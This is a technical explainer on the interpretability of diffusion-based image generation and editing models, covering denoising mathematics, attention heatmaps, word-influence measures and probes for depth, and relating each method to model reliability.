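# Interpretability of generative image models and what it contributes to reliability

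## What are generative image models, and what would make one interpretable or reliable?

A generative image model is a neural network that makes pictures or alters existing ones. The best-known kind turns a written description, the prompt, into an image. Others edit a photograph to follow an instruction, or build an image of a patient's body from scanner measurements that are too few to determine it. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. The largest contain billions of weights, which are numbers set by an automatic training procedure. Engineers can therefore write down every operation such a network performs and still be unable to explain why it produced a particular picture.

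Interpretability research looks for that explanation inside the network. A reliable model produces correct output under stated conditions, at a known error rate, with failures that someone can detect. A model can be interpretable without being reliable, or the reverse, so whether understanding a model helps make it more reliable is an empirical question. It matters most where errors do the most harm, as in medical imaging and in the simulated scenes that developers use to build self-driving cars.

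Before diffusion, the leading image models were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a GAN as two networks that improve by training against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. GANs could restyle a picture or alter a face, but they worked mostly within narrow domains and made rather coarse changes. Autoregressive models, which produce an image patch by patch, are a current alternative to diffusion, and some recent systems combine the two.

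### Training and sampling

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the standard recipe. Training begins by spoiling pictures. Take an image x_0, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, and draw random Gaussian noise ε of the same size. Then mix the two:

x_t = √ᾱ·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ)·ε

Here t counts noise levels from 1 to 1,000, and ᾱ, which depends on t, falls from almost 1 (a clean image) to almost 0 (pure noise). The formula jumps straight to any noise level, so nobody has to add the noise a little at a time. The network receives x_t and t and outputs an estimate of the noise, written ε_θ(x_t, t). Its training loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

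L = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The training program picks an image, a noise level and some noise at random, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. No one needs to label anything, because the program made the noise and so already has the right answer.

One pixel is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let x_0 = 1, the brightest possible value, let ᾱ = 0.25, which the schedule of Ho and colleagues reaches at around step 370, and let ε = 0.4. Then x_t = 0.5 × 1 + 0.866 × 0.4, or about 0.846. Suppose the network estimates the noise as 0.3. Rearranging the mixing formula turns that into an estimate of the clean pixel:

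x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ)·0.3) / √ᾱ = (0.846 − 0.260) / 0.5 ≈ 1.17

The estimate is so bright that it lies outside the permitted range. An error of 0.1 in the noise has become an error of 0.17 in the pixel, because it is multiplied by √((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ). This multiplier grows with the noise. At ᾱ = 0.01, the same error would move the pixel by nearly 1, which is half the brightness range. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) proves that minimising the noise error also minimises the error in the clean image. At any single noise level, this follows directly from the rearrangement above. Averaged over all levels, the two losses weight the levels differently, and the choice between them has practical effects. Ho and colleagues got worse pictures in their early experiments when they tried predicting x_0 directly.

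To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1,000 and applies this update until t reaches 0:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)·(x_t − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t·z

The symbol α_t is the share of signal variance that survives one noising step, and ᾱ_t is the product of all those shares up to t. Each denoising step subtracts a small part of the estimated noise, rescales the result and, except at the end, adds a little fresh noise z. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the network estimates all the noise accumulated so far, so a program could in principle remove it in one step. From a very noisy x_t, the result would be a blur, because many pictures are compatible with x_t and the estimate with the lowest squared error is close to their average. Repeated small steps lead to one of these pictures instead of their average. Every step also yields a provisional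 x̂_0, which researchers can display. When Ho and colleagues did so, large shapes appeared first and details last.

Many newer models follow a straighter path from image to noise. Stable Diffusion 3 uses rectified flow (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). The mixture is z_t = (1−t)·x_0 + t·ε, with t now running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity ε − x_0. For the pixel above, halfway along, z_t is 0.7 and the correct velocity is −0.6; subtracting half of that velocity recovers 1. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulations. The straight path on its own ranked below a conventional noise-prediction model, and ranked above it only when training sampled the middle noise levels more often. These models still turn noise into pictures in steps, and researchers generally class them as diffusion models.

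A prompt enters as an extra input c, and most systems then exaggerate its effect. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, give the usual formula, known as classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s·(ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))

The network runs once with the prompt and once with an empty one (∅), and the sampler extrapolates along the difference between the two noise estimates. If the estimates for a pixel are 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, and the scale s is 4, the sampler uses 0.2 + 4 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.6, which neither run produced. Explaining what the network computes in a single run is therefore only part of explaining the picture.

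### The networks that do the denoising

Denoising every pixel of a large image takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, denoise a compressed version of the image instead. They first train an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image x to z = E(x) and whose decoder turns z back into pixels, x̃ = D(z). With the autoencoder fixed, they train the diffusion model on z instead of x. The autoencoder that Peebles and Xie used compresses a 256 × 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, arranged in a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell. The mathematics above still applies, with z in place of x.

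Compressing an image with an autoencoder loses some information. In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) passed 4,096 photographs through several autoencoders, with no generation in between, and measured how closely the output matched the input. The early Stable Diffusion autoencoder had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.0 decibels, or a typical pixel error of between 5 and 6 per cent of the brightness range. Their own autoencoder scored 31.1 decibels, or roughly 3 per cent. That loss is modest for an illustration but more concerning for a medical image in which the diagnosis depends on a few pixels.

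For several years the denoising network was almost always a U-Net. It consists mainly of convolutions, which combine each location with its neighbours. It shrinks the grid in stages to a small bottleneck and then enlarges it again, while skip connections carry fine detail across from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The prompt enters through cross-attention. A separate text encoder converts the prompt into one vector per token (a word or part of a word). The U-Net computes a query vector Q for each image location, and a key K and a value V for each token, and combines them:

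Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how relevant that token is to that location. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The location then receives the weighted average of the values. If a location in the middle of the picture gives 0.7 of its weight to "dog", most of what it receives from the prompt at that layer comes from that word's vector.

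Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts the compressed latent into square patches and treats each as a token, so a 32 × 32 latent cut into 2 × 2 patches gives 256 tokens, and attention connects every patch to every other. They concluded that the U-Net's built-in assumptions about images were not crucial to quality. Their largest model, which took category labels rather than sentences as input, reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 2.27. FID compares the statistics of many generated images with those of real ones, and lower scores are better.

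Esser and colleagues added text conditioning through joint attention. Text and image tokens keep separate weights, but the network joins them into one sequence and applies attention to all of them at once. In a U-Net with cross-attention, the image features attend to text vectors that stay as the encoder produced them. In joint attention, the text tokens also attend to the image. This matters for interpretation because, after the first layer, the token for "dog" carries information about the picture as well as the word. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) describes this exchange as running in both directions at every layer. *From U-Nets to DiTs*, by Chen, Zhang and Zhang, traces the move to transformers between 2021 and 2025. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading models now use joint attention, including Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image.

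### Three things called "latent space"

Papers on these models use the phrase "latent space" for different objects. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review from Cardiff University, gives them separate names. X-space is the sequence of noisy images x_t in a model that works on pixels. Z-space is the compressed latent z and its noisy versions. H-space is the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and each denoising step. The review defines H-space for the U-Net, where researchers have most often studied the bottleneck, but transformers also have activations, far more of them than there are numbers in the latent. The largest model of Peebles and Xie has 28 blocks and represents a 256×256-pixel image as 256 tokens of 1,152 numbers each. Counting only the output of each block, that makes about 8.3 million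 activations per step, or about two billion over the 250 steps they used for evaluation, compared with 4,096 numbers in the latent.

A claim to have found "a direction for age in latent space" therefore needs to specify whether the direction is in z or in the network's activations. Only changing an activation while keeping the input fixed gives direct evidence about the mechanism, because moving z changes the input itself. Compression also complicates feature visualisation, an older method that synthesises an input to make one internal feature respond as strongly as possible. The method worked on image classifiers, but *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports that the compressed latent and repeated denoising make the classical version inapplicable without modification.

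### How an editing model takes its inputs

An editing model has to learn the probability of a target image x given a source image y and an instruction c, which Batifol and colleagues write as p(x | y, c). Their model encodes the source into latent tokens and appends these to the noisy tokens of the target, with a position code to distinguish the two sets. Attention then lets each target patch draw on any part of the source. The older InstructPix2Pix design, which *AffectDelta* (2026) retains, uses a U-Net and stacks the source latent onto the noisy latent channel by channel. Batifol and colleagues also tried stacking, but it did worse in initial experiments.

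Qwen-Image-Edit receives the source image in two ways. According to *Instruction-Based Video Editing by Repurposing an Image Editing Model* (2026), source tokens sit beside the target tokens, and a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) processes the instruction together with the source image. When such an edit goes wrong, the vision-language model may have misinterpreted the request or the generator may have carried it out incorrectly, and the finished image does not show which.

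A plain text-to-image model can also edit existing pictures. One method, inversion, works backwards from the source picture to noise that would regenerate it, then generates again under a new description. FlowEdit, summarised in *Instance-Specific Classifier-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion/Flow-Based Editing* (2026), skips inversion. At each step it adds the same noise to the source and to the current edit, computes one velocity under the old description and one under the new, and moves the edit by the difference.

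### Interpretability, and explanations that merely convince

Lakhani and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for insight into a model's internal mechanisms that a person can understand, and use "explainability" for after-the-fact analysis that clarifies an output without examining those mechanisms. Suppose a user asks for a red car beside a blue house and gets two red objects. Deleting "red" from the prompt and seeing the house change colour would be explainability. Finding that the patches of the house draw on the token "red" at particular layers and steps would be interpretability. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, define interpretability more broadly to include any knowledge or mechanism a model has learned that helps explain how and why it produces its outputs.

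The term "post-hoc" is somewhat confusing because Lakhani and colleagues apply it to any method that works on a finished model, including those that examine activations. A post-hoc study in their tables may well be a study of internals. They count 65 post-hoc studies and 17 that build interpretability into the model's design or training, which adds up to one more than their total of 81.

Either sort of explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces people, without being faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computes. A heat map that highlights the car for the word "car" is highly plausible because it matches what people expect, but it would look just as good if the network had determined the car's shape in some other way. To test faithfulness, researchers intervene on the model by changing an activation or a weight, then check whether the output changes as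 the explanation predicts.

A counterfactual image is a copy edited to change one property, such as a chest X-ray with the pacemaker removed. Comparing the responses of the model being tested to the original and the copy shows how they depend on that property. A generative model usually makes the edit, and it may change other properties too. If removing the pacemaker also alters the lung texture, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

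### What counts as a correct picture

Free generation has no single right answer, since countless pictures satisfy "a harbour at dusk". Correctness therefore has to mean meeting conditions that someone can check, such as the right number of boats, a legible name on the hull and no mast growing out of the water. The error rate is then the share of images that break a condition. FID does not measure this because it describes a whole batch, and it can mislead even about the batch. Lakhani and colleagues cite one study in which extra denoising steps improved FID while the frequency of particular attributes drifted further from the training data, and another in which current diffusion models captured at most 77 per cent of the diversity in their training data. Neither fault is visible in any single image, but both would affect a system trained on the output.

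Editing is stricter because the result must match the source picture everywhere outside the region the instruction concerns, though many results may be acceptable within it. Zang and colleagues describe how developers who build training sets for editing check both requirements by scoring the match between text and image and measuring the distance between the pictures before and after. A request to make it snow doesn't clearly separate what should change from what should stay, so people still have to make part of the judgement. Errors also accumulate over successive edits. Batifol and colleagues list keeping a character's appearance constant across them as an open problem, and they track it by comparing face-recognition measurements before and after each edit. A latent model also cannot leave the background strictly untouched, because its autoencoder alters it, unless other software pastes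 the original pixels back.

When a model reconstructs an image from a patient's scan, the whole image has a right answer, which is the patient's anatomy at the time of the scan. The measurements fix part of the image, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. Hallucination does the most harm in this use. It means realistic-looking content that the input, the measurements or the world does not support, so a dragon that the prompt asked for does not count. A blood vessel that the patient does not have is a hallucination, however natural it looks, and smoothing away a real lesion is an equally serious error. Error rates are easier to establish here than in the other two uses, because researchers can withhold data from a complete scan, reconstruct the image and compare the two. A clinic with only the incomplete scan cannot make that comparison, so it matters a great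 deal whether errors leave a detectable sign.

### What researchers have studied

The Cardiff review is the most systematic survey of the field, though it is becoming dated. Lakhani and colleagues searched between 20 and 28 March 2025, found 1,489 records and kept 81 studies after screening these and following up citations. Of the 81 studies, 35 examine latent space (20 activations, 10 compressed latents and 5 noisy images). Another 16 concern data attribution, which here includes tracing an output to the prompt or other inputs (10 studies), tracing it to training images (5) and identifying which kind of model made a picture (1 forensic study). A further 14 examine denoising dynamics, or how content takes shape over the denoising steps. Most of the 81 studies (73) deal with image generation, including text-to-image work, and only 8 with robotics, audio or neuroscience.

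Most of the networks in these studies are not the ones people now use. In the review's tally of architectures, Stable Diffusion's U-Nets appear 35 times and diffusion transformers 4 times. Researchers have since begun to study diffusion transformers more, sometimes with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people may be able to name. But *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for applying interpretability methods across models, still describes the methods for diffusion systems as fragmented and architecture-specific. Lin and colleagues left systems that combine image generation with a language model out of their survey because they found no mechanistic studies of them.

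The review's findings on evaluation are the most relevant to reliability. Lakhani and colleagues found that there is no standard way to test interpretability methods for diffusion models, and that researchers rely heavily on FID and the similar Inception Score. Both scores measure the quality of the generated images, so a method can score well even if its explanation of the model is wrong.

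## Which words in a prompt shape which parts of the picture?

The words of a prompt reach a U-Net's image features through cross-attention, so researchers looking for a word's influence usually start with the attention weights, which the network already computes. Each weight links one word to one location. Researchers can lay a word's weights over the finished picture as a heatmap, which for "dog" might highlight the area around a dog.

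### Making an attention heatmap

Each cross-attention layer contains several heads, which run the same calculation in parallel with different learned weights. A heatmap uses only the softmax part of that calculation and leaves out the values.

Ignoring other tokens, suppose the scaled scores at one location are 2 for "monkey", 1 for "hat" and 0 for "walking". The softmax turns them into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Repeating this at every location gives one map per word for a single head, in one layer, at one denoising step.

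Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined these maps for Stable Diffusion in *What the DAAM*. Their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), enlarges every map to the size of the image and adds up all the maps for a word across heads, layers and steps. To turn the total into a yes-or-no mask, it keeps each pixel whose value is at least a set fraction of the maximum. A fraction of 0.4 worked best.

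Tang and colleagues tested DAAM in two ways, neither of which changed anything in the model. They first checked whether its masks matched the outlines of objects. They generated 100 images from ordinary captions, traced the objects by hand and computed the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. On 80 common object types, DAAM scored 64.8 out of 100. Marking the whole image as the object scored 20.4, and the best network trained specifically for outlining scored 84.0. Human raters then judged maps for other parts of speech, where there is often no outline to trace. Average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5, and Tang and colleagues said they ran this second test to show plausibility.

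The maps can still help to diagnose failures. In 1,000 images generated from prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra", both objects appeared in 52 per cent of images when the nouns belonged to the same category and 61 per cent when they did not. Heatmaps for same-category nouns also overlapped about twice as much as those for other pairs. Both objects appeared in 72 to 78 per cent of images with low overlap, but in only 10 to 36 per cent of those with high overlap. High overlap could therefore be a sign that an object is missing, whether or not it is the cause.

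Adding up all the maps hides when and where in the network they differ. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) kept a separate map for each of 30 denoising steps. In their Stable Diffusion examples, attention moved around a lot in the early steps and settled later. They warn that viewers may take such displays as proof of causal grounding. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) scored every attention head for its relevance to a visual concept, then checked the scores by weakening heads in order of relevance. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) builds on those scores by combining maps from only the most relevant heads.

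### Heatmaps for diffusion transformers

Joint attention makes the original method harder to apply, because the text tokens no longer represent only words. To get a map for a word that isn't in the prompt, a user would also have to add that word, which would change the picture.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, get round this with extra tokens, one for each concept the user wants to find. The concept tokens pass through the network using its existing text weights, and they collect information from the image patches and from one another. The image and prompt tokens ignore them, so the picture does not change. At each layer, the method compares the attention output of every patch, o_x, with that of every concept, o_c:

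map = softmax(o_x · o_cᵀ)

ConceptAttention then averages the maps over layers. It compares the outputs of the attention operation, whereas raw cross-attention compares queries with keys, before attention has moved any information.

Helbling and colleagues tested the method by encoding real photographs, mixing them with noise and passing them through a fast version of FLUX.1. The table gives mIoU on two standard collections of outlined photographs. DINO is an image encoder that does not generate pictures, and its maps cannot separate one named class from another.

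| Method | Network | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class per image | Pascal VOC, including several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| Raw cross-attention | FLUX.1 | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| DINO attention | DINO | 69.44 | 64.33 | not tested |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |

The biggest improvement came on the set that includes images with several classes, where a method has to tell a cat from a sofa, not just find the main object. The ImageNet score fell to 61.96 when the concept tokens could not attend to one another.

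These scores are good evidence that the transformer's activations contain the positions of objects. They don't show what a prompt word did, because the photographs did not come from a prompt and the concept tokens are designed so that they cannot affect the image. A ConceptAttention map for "cat" shows where the network represents something cat-like, but not what caused that representation.

### Attention weight and actual influence

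An attention weight affects the picture only by scaling the word's value vector, and later layers can amplify or cancel the result. Suppose two words have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 at some location, and the corresponding entries in their value vectors are 0.1 and 2. They contribute 0.07 and 0.6, so the word with the fainter heatmap there contributes more than eight times as much. The weight shows where information could flow, and *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the general objection that attention to an input does not imply the final output depends on it.

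Tang and colleagues ran an experiment for another purpose that illustrates the gap. They generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", froze all the cross-attention maps, and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and then "wooden". The shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". Because the maps were frozen, the heatmap for the adjective was the same each time, so the difference had to come through the values. *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Bae, Jo and colleagues, studies this neglected part of cross-attention and finds that concepts occupy a small number of directions within it.

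Heavy attention can also have little effect. Some positions, known as attention sinks, attract a large share of the attention weight across many heads. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that penalising attention to these positions in the 50 heads where they were most dominant lowered average output scores by 0.19 per cent in FLUX.1, 0.36 per cent in Z-Image and 2.79 per cent in the autoregressive Infinity-2B. Removing the same heads lowered scores by 4.19, 2.36 and 6.56 per cent. This shows that quality barely depends on the sinks, but they may still affect the picture, which can change while scores stay level.

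Kong and colleagues propose measuring influence on the network's output instead. Let y be the word of interest, c the rest of the caption and α the noise level. For pixel j (in practice a cell of the compressed latent), their measure is

i_j = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂(x_α | c) − ε̂(x_α | y, c))_j²] dα

The program estimates the noise with and without the word, takes half the squared difference, and adds up the weighted results across noise levels. If the two estimates are 0.2 and 0.3, that noise level contributes 0.005 before weighting. The total estimates conditional mutual information, which is the information the word carries about that part of the image beyond what the rest of the caption supplies. In a pair of examples, changing one word altered the picture and changing another barely did. The new measure matched these effects, unlike the attention maps. The estimate assumes that the network is close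 to an ideal denoiser, which is not guaranteed.

*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) provides some evidence in favour of attention maps. It adds a concept to the prompt partway through generation and records whether the concept appears in the final image. The maps tended to be clearer and more focused at the moments when insertion usually succeeded, though this comparison was by eye. But a word map cannot explain details that the prompt leaves open, such as the age of "a doctor". *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) finds that such details are settled mainly by self-attention layers, in which image locations exchange information with one another.

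### Removing words and comparing pictures

The direct way to test how a word affects the picture is to delete it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) record the attention maps for a prompt in Stable Diffusion, then delete one word and generate again from the same initial noise. For each attention head, they compare the distribution of token contributions before and after the deletion, and call the size of the change a spike score. They report that heads specialise and that the pattern varies over the denoising steps.

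Despite the title, this design intervenes on the prompt. If a head's spike score is high and the hat has vanished from the picture, deleting the word caused both changes, but the head may not have caused the hat to vanish. Testing that would require disabling the head while keeping the word, which is closer to what Park and colleagues do when they weaken heads. Deleting a word can also affect the words that remain, because the text encoder mixes information between them. Removing "red", for example, can alter the vector for "car". Tang and colleagues considered perturbing prompts in 2022 but gave up the idea because even small changes produced very different images in pilot runs.

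One response is to make many changes and look for a pattern. gSMILE, which Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, developed for language models and image editors, works as follows for an instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing":

1. Create many versions of the instruction with words missing or changed, and run the editor on each.
2. Measure how far each result lies from the original result, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another.
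3. Give more weight to versions that stay close to the original instruction.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the distance from the words present. The coefficient of each word is its estimated importance.

The fit minimises Σ_j w_j(Δ_j − θ_0 − θ·z_j)², where z_j records the words in version j, Δ_j is the change in the result and w_j is the weight from step 3. The method needs no access to the network, so it also works on commercial systems that only return pictures. It is slow because each version needs its own image, and Dehghani used 30 versions in the stability tests and 60 when timing the method. It produces one number per word, so it can show that "snowing" is important but not which part of the picture the word affected. A linear formula also misses combinations, for example when "red" matters only if "car" is present.

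The thesis tests the method on the editors Instruct-Pix2Pix and Img2Img-Turbo and scores it in several ways. The accuracy score compares the importance values with reference attributions, so it depends on those attributions being correct about which words matter. The fidelity score is the more relevant test of faithfulness because it checks whether the linear formula reproduces the editor's responses.

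### Building the calculation into the network

Another option is to change the network so that each word's contribution is available by construction. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, replace the ordinary units of a Stable Diffusion U-Net with units of the form

f(x) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · ŵᵀx

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. There is no added constant, and when B is greater than 1 the output is large only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. A stack of such units reduces, for any particular input, to a single matrix multiplication W(x)x. The contribution of word i is then its own part of the product, and its relevance score is

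S_i = |Σ W(x)_i x_i| / Σ_j |Σ W(x)_j x_j|

with the inner sums running over all pixels and colour channels. If three words contribute totals of 6, 3 and −1, their scores are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for every word.

On average, "flamingo" scored 27.8 per cent and "a" scored 3.01 per cent. In one example, the prompt mentioned a shark but the picture contained none, and "shark" scored 0.18 per cent. Bernold and colleagues suggest using low scores to flag images that should be generated again. This would improve reliability by detecting failures without a second model to inspect the picture. So far the evidence is a single illustrated case, with no count of missed failures or false alarms. Sharks were also not among the five kinds of object on which the training set focused.

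The score could also be low for a word that shaped the picture, because contributions of opposite sign cancel in the inner sum. A high score does not mean the word had the right effect either. "Red" would score well if it had coloured the house instead of the car. The explanation is also incomplete, since the noisy image and the denoising step are separate inputs. To check how much this matters, Bernold and colleagues rebuilt one picture from the word contributions. After rescaling, the match was close, with a mean squared error of 0.0045. Making the model explainable also reduced image quality. It works at 64 × 64 pixels, learned from 100,000 images and produced worse pictures than conventional designs.

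### Finding the region an edit should change

Knowing which region an instruction concerns is immediately useful in image editing, because editing models often change things nobody asked them to change. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows Qwen-Image-Edit retouching a person's face while adding an object, and moving an elephant while removing something else.

They compared two ways of locating the region. The first uses attention from the image patches to the relevant words of the instruction. The second takes that attention map as a rough guess, averages the network's features inside and outside the guessed region, and assigns each patch to the average it resembles more. The feature-based masks generally matched the object better throughout denoising. Attention maps spilled into unrelated areas or caught only the most prominent part of an object, such as a fraction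 of a house. Accuracy rose with depth and peaked at layer 50. The best tokens to use depended on the task. They were the new image's tokens for an added object, the source image's tokens for a removed one, and both for a replacement. The reference outlines came from another network, SAM 3, which sometimes marked the wrong thing. For example, when the edit added a notebook, SAM 3 could also outline the notebooks already there.

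Li and Ye (2026), in *AttnRouter*, looked at where the source image exerts its influence in Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a transformer with 60 blocks. At chosen layers and steps they blended the keys and values of the source tokens into those of the image under construction:

K′ = α·K_source + (1−α)·K_new

and likewise for V. The table gives their results on 100 edits with α = 0.3, applied at all 28 steps. Both scores are similarities between embeddings, the first between result and instruction and the second between result and source.

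| Layers changed | Match to instruction | Similarity to source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.557 | Edits |
| 0–15 | 0.223 | 0.754 | Near-copy of source |
| 30–45 | 0.220 | 0.585 | Edits |
| 45–60 | 0.204 | 0.811 | Near-copy of source |

Averaging the two scores would rank both failures above the setting that works, and Li and Ye found the problem by inspecting the pictures. Layers 15–30 gave a smaller improvement than layers 30–45. Timing mattered even more. Blending in only the first seven steps kept about 96 per cent of the gain (they report 99 in the text), while blending in any later group of seven had almost no effect. MasaCtrl, an established method for U-Nets, also reuses the source's keys and values, but it cut the average score by 31 per cent here, so findings about the older architecture may not carry over.

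This experiment tested one model without human judges, and the match to the instruction hardly changed. Measuring similarity to the whole source picture also doesn't separate unwanted changes from requested ones. He and colleagues found the region easiest to read at layer 50, which is in the band of layers where blending stopped the edits altogether. The two teams used different versions of the editor and different operations, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the layer where a property is easiest to read is the best one to change.

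He and colleagues measured unwanted changes more directly, by scoring only the objects and background that the instruction did not concern. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 28, their method replaced everything outside the mask with a suitably noised copy of the source image. On a benchmark of 572 images, this raised Qwen-Image-Edit's consistency outside the edit from 90.14 to 94.37, and its instruction following rose from 70.80 to 71.15. GRAG, another method, which adjusts attention, reached 93.33 for consistency but reduced instruction following to 67.31. Consistency rose less on a second editor, Step1X-Edit, from 94.03 to 94.79, because there was less to correct.

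The improvement is useful, but it does not confirm an explanation of how the editor works, because copying the source back protects the background regardless of what the network computed there. An accurate hand-drawn mask should protect it too. The protection is also incomplete, since the steps after the last replacement can still alter the background. Adding a replacement at step 20 preserved more of the source in edits that removed or replaced something, but it made the pictures look less natural, with visible faults near object boundaries. When the editor shifted the viewpoint of the whole scene, the restored areas no longer lined up with the new ones, and the result looked like two photographs stitched together.

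## What does a model represent about a scene before the image is finished?

Prompts rarely specify which surface is nearest the viewer, yet finished pictures usually have a coherent foreground and background. Tracing the influence of a prompt's words reveals little of what the network computes about such features of the scene. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from the network's activations.

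### How a linear probe works

Most probes are linear, so that they have little capacity to work out the property themselves. For depth, the procedure is:

1. Generate many pictures and save the activations at one layer and one denoising step.
2. Label every location in the finished pictures with its depth.
3. Fit one set of weights w so that the prediction d̂ = w·a is close to the label, where a is the activation at that location.
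4. Test the weights on pictures that played no part in the fitting.

If the activation is (2, −1, 3) and the weights are (0.5, 0.2, −0.1), the predicted depth is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5.

A probe has so many activations to use that it can find patterns by chance, so a good score means little without a control. One control trains the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If that probe does as well, training did not create the information the probes use. Another control shuffles the labels, pairing each picture's activations with a different picture's depth map. If the probe still has some success, it comes from regularities common to most pictures, such as the floor being nearer than the sky.

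### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

In the best-known study of this kind, *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) probed Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained without explicit depth information. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used an early U-Net. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and used two other networks to label the depth and the main foreground object. They discarded unsuitable pictures and used 246 of the remaining 617 to train the probes and 371 to test them. They fitted a separate probe to each of the 16 self-attention layers at every step.

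The table gives their main results. Overlap is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. Depth error is a root mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Activations probed | Foreground overlap, step 5 | Foreground overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising U-Net | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
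| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| U-Net with random weights (best result) | not reported | 0.30 | not reported | 0.95 |

At step 5, when the picture still looked like noise to a person, a probe could read the layout from the U-Net almost as well as at the end. The depth-labelling network failed on the partly denoised pictures until step 11. A probe on the autoencoder's compressed latent scored poorly at step 5, which suggests that the U-Net computes the layout. Chen and colleagues did not run a shuffled-label control, but the gap between the trained and random networks is large.

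They then tested whether the U-Net uses this information. They shifted the foreground mask by 90 to 120 pixels vertically and horizontally, then adjusted the activations at the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted mask. The prompt, starting noise and weights stayed the same. Over 1,855 attempts, the median overlap between the shifted mask and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited picture. Shifting the depth map in the same way, at the first three steps, gave a median depth error of 0.63 instead of 1.02. These results suggest that the network uses the directions the probes found, though a control with an equally large change in a random direction would have made the case stronger.

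Since the layout can be read a third of the way through, it might be possible to abandon a bad composition early. This study doesn't show that this would work. The team discarded visually corrupted pictures, about 10 per cent of the total, because the labelling networks were unreliable on them, but an early warning would need to catch those pictures.

### Layout and meaning in diffusion transformers

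Later work has found signs that layout forms early in transformers too. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) identifies cross-attention heads that connect relation words to positions in the image. These heads become active at step 0, before any image information is available. For "above", their attention scores increase smoothly from the bottom of the image to the top, and later heads use this signal to place the object.

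Some newer models produce a picture in a single step, so there are no early steps to probe. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports that successive layers in these models play a role similar to that of steps, with estimates of the clean image improving from one layer to the next.

*EagleDepth* (2026) turns the transformer FLUX.2 [klein] into a depth estimator by training additional weights within its blocks. This is weaker evidence of what the original model represents than a probe would be, because the new training may have supplied some of the knowledge.

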